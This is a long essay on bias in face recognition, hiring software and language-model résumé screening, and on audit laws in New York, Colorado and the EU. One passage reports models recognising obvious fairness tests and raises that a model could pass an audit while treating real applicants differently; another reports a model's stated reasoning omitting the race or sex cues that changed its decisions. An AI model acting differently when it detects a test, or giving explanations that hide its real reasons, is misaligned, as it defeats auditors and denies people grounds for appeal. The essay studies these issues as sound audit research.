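A restriction based on a system's errors loses its justification as those errors disappear. For many opponents of face recognition, errors were never the main problem. Suppose police film a protest of 1,000 people and compare every face with driving licence photos. A program that recognises 70 per cent of the protesters gives the police 700 names, and a perfect one gives them 1,000. Anyone who thinks the government shouldn't keep a list of protesters has more to fear from the perfect program. Correcting a program's bias would only make Black and white protesters equally likely to be on the list.

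Benjamin's history of the Polaroid ID-2 makes the same point, since a camera that photographed dark skin well helped South Africa control Black citizens. Immigration and Customs Enforcement now uses face recognition to check people's immigration status. Better accuracy would spare some American citizens wrongful detention, but it wouldn't answer the objection that agents shouldn't be able to identify strangers in the street.

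Supporters of facial recognition can answer that the harm comes from particular uses. Police in New Delhi used it to identify almost 3,000 missing children, and about 131 million Americans use it every day, many of them to unlock a phone. A ban on every use would end those benefits. But supporters who argue this accept that a legislature has to decide which uses to allow, and it can't decide that from NIST's error rates alone.

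### Which facts favour repair and which favour refusal

A useful test is whether the people a system judges would still have a serious complaint if it made no mistakes. If they would, as tracked protesters would, redesign cannot resolve the complaint, and the choice is to forbid that use or defend it openly. If the complaint would disappear, as it largely would for patients who missed out on extra care because of a badly chosen prediction target, redesign is worth trying.

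Whether repair works depends on the system's owner as much as on the software. Somebody must be able to find out when the system is wrong, including about people it rejected, and must have the power and money to change it. Houston's school district refused to correct a teacher's score even when it was wrong. Amsterdam met these conditions better than most governments, and its officials could see within months that the model wasn't working. Outsiders have good reason to oppose a system, even one with a harmless purpose, if its owner won't measure the results or would keep it whatever they were.

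It also matters how much harm a mistake does, and to whom. Smart Check's false positives led to demands for bank statements and perhaps a visit from an investigator. De Zwart's alternative could use much the same records and a similar model, and it would also make mistakes, perhaps with the same bias at first. But a false positive would mean that someone got a letter about a benefit they couldn't claim. A city can reasonably run that model while it is still learning how to repair it. A system that can put someone in jail for six months has to be repaired before it is used, and the existing process should stay in place until the repairs have worked, unless that process does more harm.

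## Do the arguments hold for hiring software and language models?

The owner of a system can fix it only if someone finds out whom it wrongly rejected, and in hiring that rarely happens. O'Neil's main case is Kyle Behm, the student with bipolar disorder. 99% Invisible's *The Age of the Algorithm* recounts that he had taken time off college for treatment and then applied for a part-time job at Kroger, a grocery chain where a friend worked. The friend offered to vouch for him, but Behm failed the Kronos personality test that Kroger used, and nobody called him for an interview.

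Most applicants in Behm's position never learn why they were rejected, but his friend told him. Behm then told his father, a lawyer, that some of the test's questions resembled ones he had answered in hospital. A medical examination at that stage of hiring would have been illegal under the Americans with Disabilities Act, so his father brought a class action against Kroger. According to O'Neil's book, he also put six other companies that used the test on notice, including Home Depot and Walgreens.

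O'Neil accepts that some jobs suit some personalities, such as dealing with angry customers in a call centre. She objects that the companies sell the same test to every business that will buy it. One test can then shut a person out of many jobs, but Behm's story doesn't show how often it rejects people who would have done the job well. O'Neil's first step would be to measure "for whom this fails", but an employer, like the lender, has no results for the people it turned away.

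Her other example shows software copying past decisions. In the 1970s Geoffrey Franglen, of St George's Hospital Medical School in London, wrote a program to screen applicants the way the admissions staff did. By 1979 its results matched the staff's up to 95 per cent of the time, and by 1982 it did all the initial screening. It marked down women and people whose names didn't sound European. A 1988 editorial, reproduced by the AI Incident Database, reported that as many as 60 of the 2,000 applicants each year may have missed an interview purely because of their sex or racial origin.

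Mullainathan could also cite this case. St George's had a better record of admitting ethnic minorities than many other London medical schools. Among students taking final examinations from 1982 to 1984, 12 per cent at St George's had non-European names, compared with 5 per cent at Westminster. Selectors elsewhere may have been more prejudiced, but investigators had no program to examine there. Even so, the bias at St George's lasted for years. The program's operator told a superior about it, but nothing happened until two senior lecturers went to the Commission for Racial Equality in 1986.

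Amazon repeated the mistake with machine learning. Reuters reported in 2018 that the company had built a tool to rate job applicants using about ten years of past résumés, most of them from men. The tool marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". Amazon's engineers removed the effect of particular words but couldn't be sure other words wouldn't have the same effect, and the company abandoned the project.

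### What changes when a language model reads the applications

An employer can use a general language model without training it on past hiring decisions, by giving it a job advertisement, an applicant's résumé and an instruction. The model's developers first train it to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, and it learns the text's associations, including prejudiced ones. They then train it again, using ratings of its answers, to make helpful answers more likely and offensive ones less likely. The first stage could teach the model old prejudices and the second could weaken them, so nobody can work out its bias from the history of hiring alone.

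Even a bias that affects every applicant will change few decisions. Suppose a model must answer "yes" or "no" to whether an applicant should get an interview, and always gives the likelier word. If a white-sounding name adds two percentage points to the chance of "yes", an applicant at 10 or 90 per cent gets the same answer under either name. The name changes the decision only for applicants just below 50 per cent. The size of the gap researchers find therefore depends partly on how many applicants are close to 50 per cent and partly on the strength of the association.

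Researchers measure the gap by adapting Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment, giving a model job applications that are identical except for the name. The test doesn't require records of how rejected applicants would have performed, which employers lack, because two applications that differ only in the name should get the same answer.

### Results that point in opposite directions

Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan (2024) tested language models that turn each résumé and job description into a list of numbers, then rank the résumés by how close their numbers are to the job description's. Résumés with white or male names usually ranked higher, as a reader of any of the four books would expect.

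Jiafu An and colleagues (2025) got a more complicated result when they tested several models. In an early version of the study, *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (2024), they put names on résumés at random and asked OpenAI's GPT to score each résumé from 0 to 100. According to *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), the final study found that women's names got higher scores than men's, and that Black men's names got lower scores at comparable levels of qualification. A study that reported only the average gap between Black and white applicants could miss this, because two extra points for Black women and two fewer for Black men would cancel out.

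*Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) cites David Rozado's test of 22 models and 70 professions, in which nearly all the models preferred female candidates. It adds that which sex a model favours may depend on how researchers frame the task and on gendered language in the job description. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared named résumés with nameless copies and found that some models lowered the score when any name appeared, while others raised it. An employer that removed names from only some applications could therefore treat applicants unfairly for reasons unrelated to race or sex.

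The largest gaps appeared when the instructions looked more like those of a real company. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, started with short prompts that told the models not to discriminate, and found almost no bias. They then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page, or an instruction to accept only the top 10 per cent. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 per cent, always in favour of Black and female candidates. The gap for one model, Mistral Small 24B, rose from 2 to 11 per cent.

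This happened with seven models from several companies, including GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. But there were only about 110 real résumés, all from information technology. The prompts also usually lacked a detailed job description, which would give a model more to base its answer on than a name.

Removing names would not have been enough. Karvonen and Marks took anonymous résumés and added membership of a college alumni group. The college was either historically Black, such as Howard, or mostly white, such as Georgetown. The models favoured the résumés that listed historically Black colleges. A college can act as a proxy for race, just as the eastern district did for the lender.

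They had more success changing the models' internal numbers. A language model turns a text into long lists of numbers, and the researchers found the direction in which those numbers differed between texts about Black people and texts about white people. If the texts about Black people average 2 along this direction and those about white people average 6, the correction sets every résumé's value to 4, so this difference can no longer affect the decision. The correction usually reduced the gap to under 1 per cent, and always to under 2.5 per cent, although one model lost almost four points on a test of general knowledge. The method requires access to a model's internal numbers, which an employer renting a commercial model doesn't usually have.

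### Tests in 2026

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 models the same task: to say "yes" or "no" to a phone interview for entry-level applicants to real American jobs. Each model judged 24,024 pairs that differed only in having a Black or a white name, and 13 of the models also judged 48,048 pairs of men and women. This is how four of them did, in percentage points:

| Model | Race favoured | Sex favoured |
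|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | White, by 2.12 | Men, by 1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | No clear gap | Women, by 5.80 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Black, by 1.04 | Women, by 2.12 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | No clear gap | No clear gap |

GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, was the only model to favour white or male names. It accepted only the white applicant in 953 of 24,024 pairs and only the Black applicant in 443, a gap of 2.12 percentage points. All the other models came out in 2024 or later, and each showed either no clear racial gap or a preference for Black names. The largest such preference was 3.01 points, in a small model from Meta. GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, was close to neutral on both race and sex.

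That looks better than the human record. Gao and colleagues cite a field experiment in which researchers sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large American firms and found a gap of 1.6 percentage points in favour of white names. But comparing gaps in percentage points can mislead when acceptance rates differ. In the original résumé experiment, employers called back so few people that a gap of 3.2 points meant 50 per cent more calls for white applicants. If a model accepts half of all applicants, a gap of 2 points gives the favoured group only about 4 per cent more acceptances.

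The claim that the bias reversed between generations also depends on a single old model. An and colleagues found lower scores for Black men in models newer than that one, so the change was probably less clear-cut than Gao's results suggest.

*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, September 2026), a more careful study, found almost no difference between how language models treated white applicants and other groups. The researchers sent 40,726 requests to three American models (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.1 Pro) and two Chinese ones (Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3). The requests covered hiring, lending and emergency medicine, and asked for a rating, a yes-or-no decision or a ranking of four people. The researchers chose 36 comparisons between white applicants and other groups in advance, and none showed a clear difference once they had allowed for the number of tests. The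 models shortlisted Black job applicants 0.2 percentage points less often than white ones, a difference that could easily be chance. They rated Black names about a twentieth of a point higher on a five-point scale.

The order of the candidates mattered at least as much. The first person on the list gained about a tenth of a place in a ranking of four. An employer that listed applicants alphabetically would therefore give a small advantage to those with surnames early in the alphabet, much as alphabetical order made the Toronto pupils whose names began with Z wait for lessons.

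Vohra and Ravikiran also checked whether models could recognise a test. When all four applications were identical except for the names, and the researchers asked what the request was for, the models' answers described it as a test of fairness or bias 89 per cent of the time. The models always ranked the four equally. A company could therefore pass an obvious audit with a model that treated real applicants differently. To guard against this, the researchers also varied the applicants' qualifications, while ensuring that no racial group was better qualified overall. The answers then mentioned a fairness test only 2 per cent of the time, and the models still showed no clear racial preference.

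This is good evidence that the models were not hiding a large bias against particular names. It doesn't show that the gaps Karvonen and Marks found have disappeared, because Vohra and Ravikiran used short prompts that didn't describe a company's culture or demand the top 10 per cent of candidates. They also had only 12 basic profiles in each field. To find out, somebody would need to give the newest models the longer prompts and disguise the test.

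### Prejudice that a name doesn't reveal

Valentin Hofmann and colleagues (2024) tested language models for racial bias using dialect instead of names. In African American English, "he be working late" means that he usually works late, and the grammar is as regular as that of standard English. They gave models the same statements in both dialects and asked about the speaker's character, likely job and fate in court. Models that gave positive answers when asked directly about Black people still linked speakers of African American English with negative traits and less prestigious jobs, and were more likely to convict them in hypothetical trials. Training on human ratings had made the direct answers more positive without removing the prejudice against the dialect.

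This fits Benjamin's idea of the New Jim Code better than any of the résumé experiments do, because the models seemed fairer than people had been in the past while treating some Black speakers worse. The models are now old, and the size of the effect may differ in current ones. But the result shows that a test with names can miss bias against a dialect, and Vohra and Ravikiran acknowledge that their findings may not apply to dialect. Résumés are usually in standard English, but chatbot interviews and transcripts of phone calls may not be, so employers who use models for those need a separate test.

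### The complaint of overcorrection

In February 2024 Google withdrew its Gemini chatbot's feature for making pictures of people, after users who asked for German soldiers from 1943 received pictures of Black and Asian people in Nazi-era uniforms. Google explained that it had tuned the feature to show a range of people but had not accounted for requests where a range was plainly wrong. Critics took the pictures as proof that technology companies were replacing an old bias with a new one, and their complaint later influenced a federal order on AI bias.

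Google's aim was reasonable for some requests. A request for "a doctor" has no single correct answer, and a page of white men would repeat the pattern that Noble found in image searches. But images of soldiers in a particular army should fit the facts about that army. There is also a correct way to treat identical job applications, which is to give them the same decision, so a model that favors the Black applicant is as wrong as one that favors the white applicant.

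A justified correction for the bias of human employers would require measuring how far a qualification understates Black applicants' ability, then adding that much. This follows from Kleinberg and colleagues' argument about pupils whose teachers mark them too low. Some people might welcome the preferences in these experiments as such a correction, but they appeared without any such measurement and changed when the prompt mentioned a company's culture.

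Nobody has yet proved that efforts to prevent offensive answers caused the reversal. Gao and colleagues think this is likely, since models that favoured Black names also tended to favour women. But GPT-3.5-turbo was also trained on human ratings and still favoured white men, so such training doesn't always have this effect. Karvonen and Marks tested whether the company description was to blame instead. They deleted every phrase about diversity from the text on Meta's culture, and the gaps stayed about the same size. The most direct test would be to give one model the same résumés before and after its second stage of training, which its developer could easily do.

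### Mobley v. Workday

The court in the main American lawsuit over hiring software has not yet decided whether the software discriminates. WSB-TV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (2026) reports that Derek Mobley sued Workday, which sells programs that employers use to manage applications, in 2023, claiming that its algorithm had discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled. In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed older applicants to join an age-discrimination claim as a group, and more than 15,000 have done so. In June 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss the discrimination claims, according to Sellers's *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (2026). In September, BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reported that the plaintiffs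 now want to bring a class action.

Workday answered on 10 November. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises two filings, one opposing the class action and the other asking the court to break up the group bringing the age claim. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It says the case concerns three features, built by two companies from different data, and that each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to set them up. It also says there is no evidence that its AI scored the people who joined the age claim. According to Mills's *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (2026), the court will hear arguments on 9 March 2027.

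Workday's point about settings is serious, because if one employer uses a feature to reject people and another never switches it on, a rejection by the first proves nothing about the second. This also weakens O'Neil's picture of many employers judging applicants by the same system, although more than 11,500 organisations use the software. But the argument about missing evidence shows why she worried about secrecy. Applicants don't see their scores and usually can't tell whether they were scored, so the proof must come from Workday and its customers. If the court breaks up the group, thousands of people will have to look for that proof separately. The résumé experiments can't supply it, because none of them tested Workday's features.

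### What the authors foresaw and what they didn't

O'Neil's complaint about opacity applies even more strongly to language models, because they can produce an explanation that leaves out the cause. Karvonen and Marks studied 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or sex. Its written reasoning never mentioned race or sex. A rejected applicant who asked for the reasons would get a sensible paragraph about skills and experience and have nothing to appeal against. Broussard's case for a person who can hear an appeal is strong here, but that person would need to rerun the application with the name changed, not just read the explanation.

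Scale still matters. When a model screens a million applicants from one group, a gap of one percentage point changes the result for 10,000 of them. When a developer replaces a model, every employer using it may start treating applicants differently on the same day, without deciding to. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini favoured Black names by 0.61 points, while GPT-5.4-mini showed no clear bias either way. Noble's emphasis on the company is useful here because the developer's choices can matter more than the employer's history.

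The books are wrong where they suggest that automation will always repeat the old pattern. O'Neil wrote that big data processes "codify the past". That was true of St George's and Amazon, where people had fitted a program to earlier choices, but it is a poor guide to language models, several of which have favoured the groups that employers used to reject. This reversal may not extend to every old prejudice. *Can AI Judge You?* cites one study in which models shortlisted people with dominant-caste Indian names more often, and another that changed the names in Indian interview transcripts and found no significant effect. An auditor would have to look for bias in both directions to find both the gaps that Karvonen and Marks found and the prejudice against a dialect.

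## Have audit rules and discrimination laws done what the authors asked?

In July 2023 New York City became the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial software. Its Local Law 144 covers programs that screen people for jobs or promotion. O'Neil had wanted audits for years. She complained in her book that the verdicts of harmful models were "beyond dispute or appeal", and when the Los Angeles Times interviewed her in December 2016 she had just founded a company to audit algorithms.

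O'Neil also wanted Congress to extend existing laws. The Fair Credit Reporting Act lets Americans see their credit reports and correct mistakes, and she wanted similar rights over the unofficial scores that companies compile from other data. She thought the Americans with Disabilities Act should cover personality tests like the one Kyle Behm took. Noble wanted regulators to oversee search companies, and Benjamin suggested audits too. Most of these proposals are based on the idea that people should be able to find out that a system has judged them and challenge the result.

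O'Neil described a fuller plan in AlgorithmWatch's *Lawmakers should provide rule-based descriptions*. Lawmakers would turn each discrimination law into an explicit rule for algorithms, auditors would publish their results, and companies could use only algorithms that complied. New York required audits and publication of the results but set no such rules.

### What a New York audit measures

An employer covered by the law must hire an independent auditor every year, post a summary of the results on its website and tell applicants that it uses the software. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and racial group by dividing the percentage of that group selected by the percentage selected from the most successful group. If a tool selects 50 per cent of white applicants and 30 per cent of Black applicants, the ratio for Black applicants is 30 ÷ 50 = 0.6. Federal agencies have long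 used a rule of thumb, the four-fifths rule, that treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. New York makes employers publish the ratio but doesn't forbid them to use a tool with a low one.

The ratio doesn't measure whether a tool picks good workers. A tool that chose people at random would score close to 1, and *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) found audits based on scores from a random-number generator. The rules allow test data when there are too few real results.

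For tools that give scores instead of decisions, the auditor counts how many people in each group score above the median. This can hide a gap if the employer interviews far fewer than half of its applicants. For example, if 54 of 100 men and 46 of 100 women score above the median, the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.85. If the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, 12 men and 8 women, the ratio of their interview rates is 0.67.

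The audit also covers only race, ethnicity and sex. It would not have examined how a personality test affects people with a mental illness, which was Behm's complaint, or how software affects people over 40, which is part of the case against Workday. It leaves out hiring decisions made after the software is used. Vecchione, Barocas and Levy (2021), in *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice*, warn that an audit can cover only a "thin slice" of a hiring process. They cite a review of more than 100 hiring experiments that found substantial further discrimination after employers decided whom to interview.

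### Why so few employers published one

A few months after the law took effect, 155 Cornell University students looked for audits as a job-seeker might, spending up to half an hour on each employer. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports that of 391 employers, 18 had published an audit and 13 a notice to applicants. Of the 267 that were advertising jobs in the city, only 14 had published an audit.

Nobody can tell how many of the others broke the law, because employers decide for themselves whether it applies. Under the city's rules, the law covers software only if an employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached another way. An employer that gives the score half the weight, and experience and education a quarter each, needs an audit, but one that buys the same software and weights all three equally doesn't. Of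 the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

Covered employers also had a reason not to publish their audits. A published ratio of 0.6 could help a rejected applicant sue under federal law, and a lawsuit might cost far more than the city's fine of up to $1,500 per violation per day. Auditors told researchers that some clients had paid for an audit and then decided not to post it. Nearly all the ratios the students found were above 0.8, but that may be because employers with worse results withheld them.

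DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes a December 2025 review in which the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement of the law "ineffective". The agency in charge had found one problem in 32 published audits, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The agency mostly relied on complaints, but 75 per cent of the reviewers' test calls about hiring software to the city's helpline never reached the agency. The agency has since agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations.

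### What the published audits are worth

Gerchick and colleagues collected 116 audits that had appeared by November 2024, and 53 per cent included at least one ratio below 0.8. Each audit contains many ratios and one low figure is enough to count, which makes the result sound much worse than what the students found. Among the sets of results with a low ratio, 41 per cent showed a non-white group doing worse than white applicants, while the rest showed no clear pattern.

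Even the better results are doubtful, because 83 per cent of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose a tool selects 50 per cent of men and 40 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.8, but another 50 applicants didn't give their sex. If all 50 were women, the ratio could be as low as about 0.53 if the tool rejected them all (40 of 150 women selected), or as high as 1.2 if it selected them all (90 of 150). When Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for real audits, 70 per cent of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that the missing applicants are unlikely all to belong to one group. If the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as everyone else, the figure was 28 per cent.

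An applicant can't always tell which employer's results she is reading. The rules let employers pool their data, and several, including JetBlue and Pfizer, seem to have published figures from the same analyses of tools made by HireVue, which sells software for video interviews.

### O'Neil's firm and HireVue

O'Neil's company, O'Neil Risk Consulting and Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA), audited a HireVue product in 2020. The product scored recent graduates and other young applicants on eight qualities, such as adaptability and drive, using recorded interview answers and computer games. In the case the auditors studied, the employer interviewed the highest scorers, rejected the lowest and had people review the rest.

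ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) explains that the auditors asked people inside and outside HireVue how the software might fail, including groups that represented minority and neuro-atypical candidates. The auditors and the company then agreed which worries were most serious. Through this process, they found that HireVue was setting aside about 5 per cent of videos for a human to score because they contained too little speech, and that minority candidates were more likely to give very short answers, such as "I don't know". A New York audit would probably have missed this. HireVue began to score short answers by algorithm, which made each group equally likely to get a human reviewer. But this doesn't show that the change helped the candidates with short answers, who might have done better with a human reviewer.

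The auditors also concluded that the software accurately predicted the scores that trained reviewers or standard tests would have given. That alone is weak reassurance, since the admissions program at St George's also matched the decisions of the staff it copied. HireVue at least tested its scores for gaps between groups.

In January 2021 HireVue announced that the audit had found its "assessments work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". Those words appear in ORCAA's report. But HireVue (2021) also called the product a "representative use case", whereas the report says the case was "not necessarily common or representative" of HireVue's business. People had to sign a legal agreement before they could read the report.

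Alex Engler, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, accused HireVue of misrepresenting the audit. Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* adds that the auditors worked from the company's documents and did not analyse its data or test its models. HireVue's chief executive, Kevin Parker, rejected the accusation in VentureBeat's *What algorithm auditing startups need to succeed* and said he was proud of the outcome. Engler was right, at least about the word "representative". But ORCAA made the publicity easy by writing such a favourable sentence about software it hadn't tested.

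### When the client pays

O'Neil knew that auditors depend on the companies they judge. She told AlgorithmWatch that part of the problem is that "the client pays", and that the makers of the worst algorithms would never hire her. Laws that require audits, like New York's, reach some of those companies, but the companies can still choose a lenient auditor. Gerchick and colleagues found that one auditor declared tools to have "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for most applicants. They found no published audit in which that auditor gave a failing result.

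Academics can sometimes avoid the problem by studying a system without its owner's help. In *Problematic Machine Behavior*, Bandy (2021) reviewed 62 audits of systems the public can use, including 25 of search engines. Hiring software is harder to reach, so the auditor usually needs a contract. A good contract helps, as it did when researchers at Northeastern University audited the hiring company Pymetrics. They examined source code and data for seven models, were paid before the results were known and kept the right to publish.

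Stronger evidence comes from pollution control. In Gujarat, India, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their emissions, and the auditors often reported false readings. Esther Duflo and colleagues ran an experiment, published in 2013, that assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a common fund and spot-checked their work. False reports of compliance fell by about 80 per cent, and the factories polluted less. New York could try this with hiring software, though it would also need a standard for auditors to apply. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules leave auditors to decide what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

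### Do disparate-impact rules lead to quotas?

The impact ratio comes from the American law of disparate impact. In a 1971 case about a power company's tests and diploma requirements, the Supreme Court held that an employer could discriminate illegally without intending to. Workers must first show that a practice causes a substantial gap between groups. The employer must then prove that the practice is related to the job. Even if it does, the workers can win by showing that a less unequal method would have served as well. Supporters say that software makes this law more necessary because a formula has no intentions. Amazon's software marked down women's résumés, although nobody at the company set out to do that.

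Opponents object that the law presses employers to hire by race and sex. Suppose a firm selects 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women. It needs to select ten more women to raise the ratio of women's selection rate to men's from 0.6 to 0.8. It could reach 0.8 either by dropping a requirement that has nothing to do with the job, which is what supporters want, or by moving ten women up the list because they are women, which is a quota.

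New Haven, Connecticut, acted under this pressure in 2004, when it threw out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because hardly any minority candidates would have been promoted. The Supreme Court ruled in 2009 that the city had illegally discriminated against the firefighters who had done well, most of them white. Supporters can reply that American law also forbids quotas, and that an employer with a valid test has a defence. HireVue's method suggests a better answer. The company says it removes inputs that are closely linked to race, sex or age and do little to predict the result, which can narrow a gap without picking anyone by race. But when a closely linked input also predicts the result well, an employer has to choose between keeping it and narrowing the gap, and O'Neil's explicit rule would make that choice harder to avoid.

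President Trump sided with the opponents in an April 2025 executive order. He argued that disparate-impact law drives businesses to "racial balancing" and told federal agencies to give its enforcement low priority. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which handles complaints of job discrimination, stopped pursuing disparate-impact cases that September. The order couldn't repeal the law, so workers can still sue, as Mobley has. But they have lost the help of federal investigators, who could demand records that applicants never see.

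A second order, issued in July 2025 against "woke AI", directed federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. As an example of the problem it was meant to address, it cited a model that had changed the race or sex of historical figures in pictures. The order applies to government purchases, so it doesn't regulate how private employers screen applicants.

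### Colorado and the European Union

In 2024, Colorado passed a much broader law than New York's. It would have required companies that built or used AI for important decisions, such as those about jobs, loans and housing, to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination and to assess their systems for it. People would have had a right to an explanation of an unfavourable decision and to an appeal, with human review where feasible. Supporters argued that people can't protect themselves from a system they don't know about. Technology companies called the duties vague and expensive, especially for small firms. The legislature postponed the law's start from February to June 2026.

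In December 2025 Trump signed a third order, which set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In it he singled out Colorado's law, saying it might force models to give false results to avoid unequal effects on different groups. That could happen if a company altered accurate predictions to make the groups' results match. But reducing a disparity doesn't always make a model less accurate. In the health-risk case, the correction made the scores a better measure of illness.

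Colorado replaced its law in May 2026, before it took effect. The new version is due to start on 1 January 2027. It drops the required assessments and the general duty to prevent discrimination, but keeps many of the protections for individuals: notice, an explanation, and a chance to correct wrong data and ask for human review. Existing discrimination laws still apply.

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, classes most software for hiring, credit scoring and welfare decisions as high-risk. Developers of this software will have to examine their data for bias, keep records and allow for human oversight, although most can check their own compliance without an outside auditor. These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but in May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone them to December 2027. The European Commission had argued that the technical standards companies needed were not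 ready, while civil rights groups objected that a delay would leave people unprotected. Some of the Act's bans took effect in February 2025, including one on predicting that a person will commit a crime based solely on a profile of them.

Europeans already had some rights under data protection law. A phone company had refused an Austrian woman a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit check. In February 2025 the EU's highest court ruled that she was entitled to a clear explanation of how her data had been used, and that calling the method a trade secret was not enough to refuse her one.

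### What has changed for the people scored

There is no good evidence that New York's law has changed who gets hired. *Null Compliance* concludes that researchers can't know whether the law has reduced discrimination, increased it or made it harder to monitor. One employer told the paper's researchers that it had stopped using the software for jobs in the city. Its applicants may be better or worse off, depending on how biased its recruiters are.

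The law gives applicants little help in challenging a result. It doesn't give them the right to see their own scores, and employers don't have to offer another way to apply unless a different law requires it. The students often couldn't find the notices and audits within half an hour, and none of the reports explained enough to help someone decide whether to apply. By May 2026, O'Neil herself was warning that audits can create a false sense of security (Frazier and O'Neil 2026, in *Scaling Laws*).

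Measuring the effect of New York City's law would require records of who applied and who was hired, before and after it began, from employers in the city and similar ones elsewhere. The city didn't ask for these records. The duties in Colorado's original law will never be tested, and the EU's have yet to start. The clearest gains so far have come from individual challenges, such as the Austrian case and the Houston teachers' settlement, though these helped people who already knew a score had been used against them.
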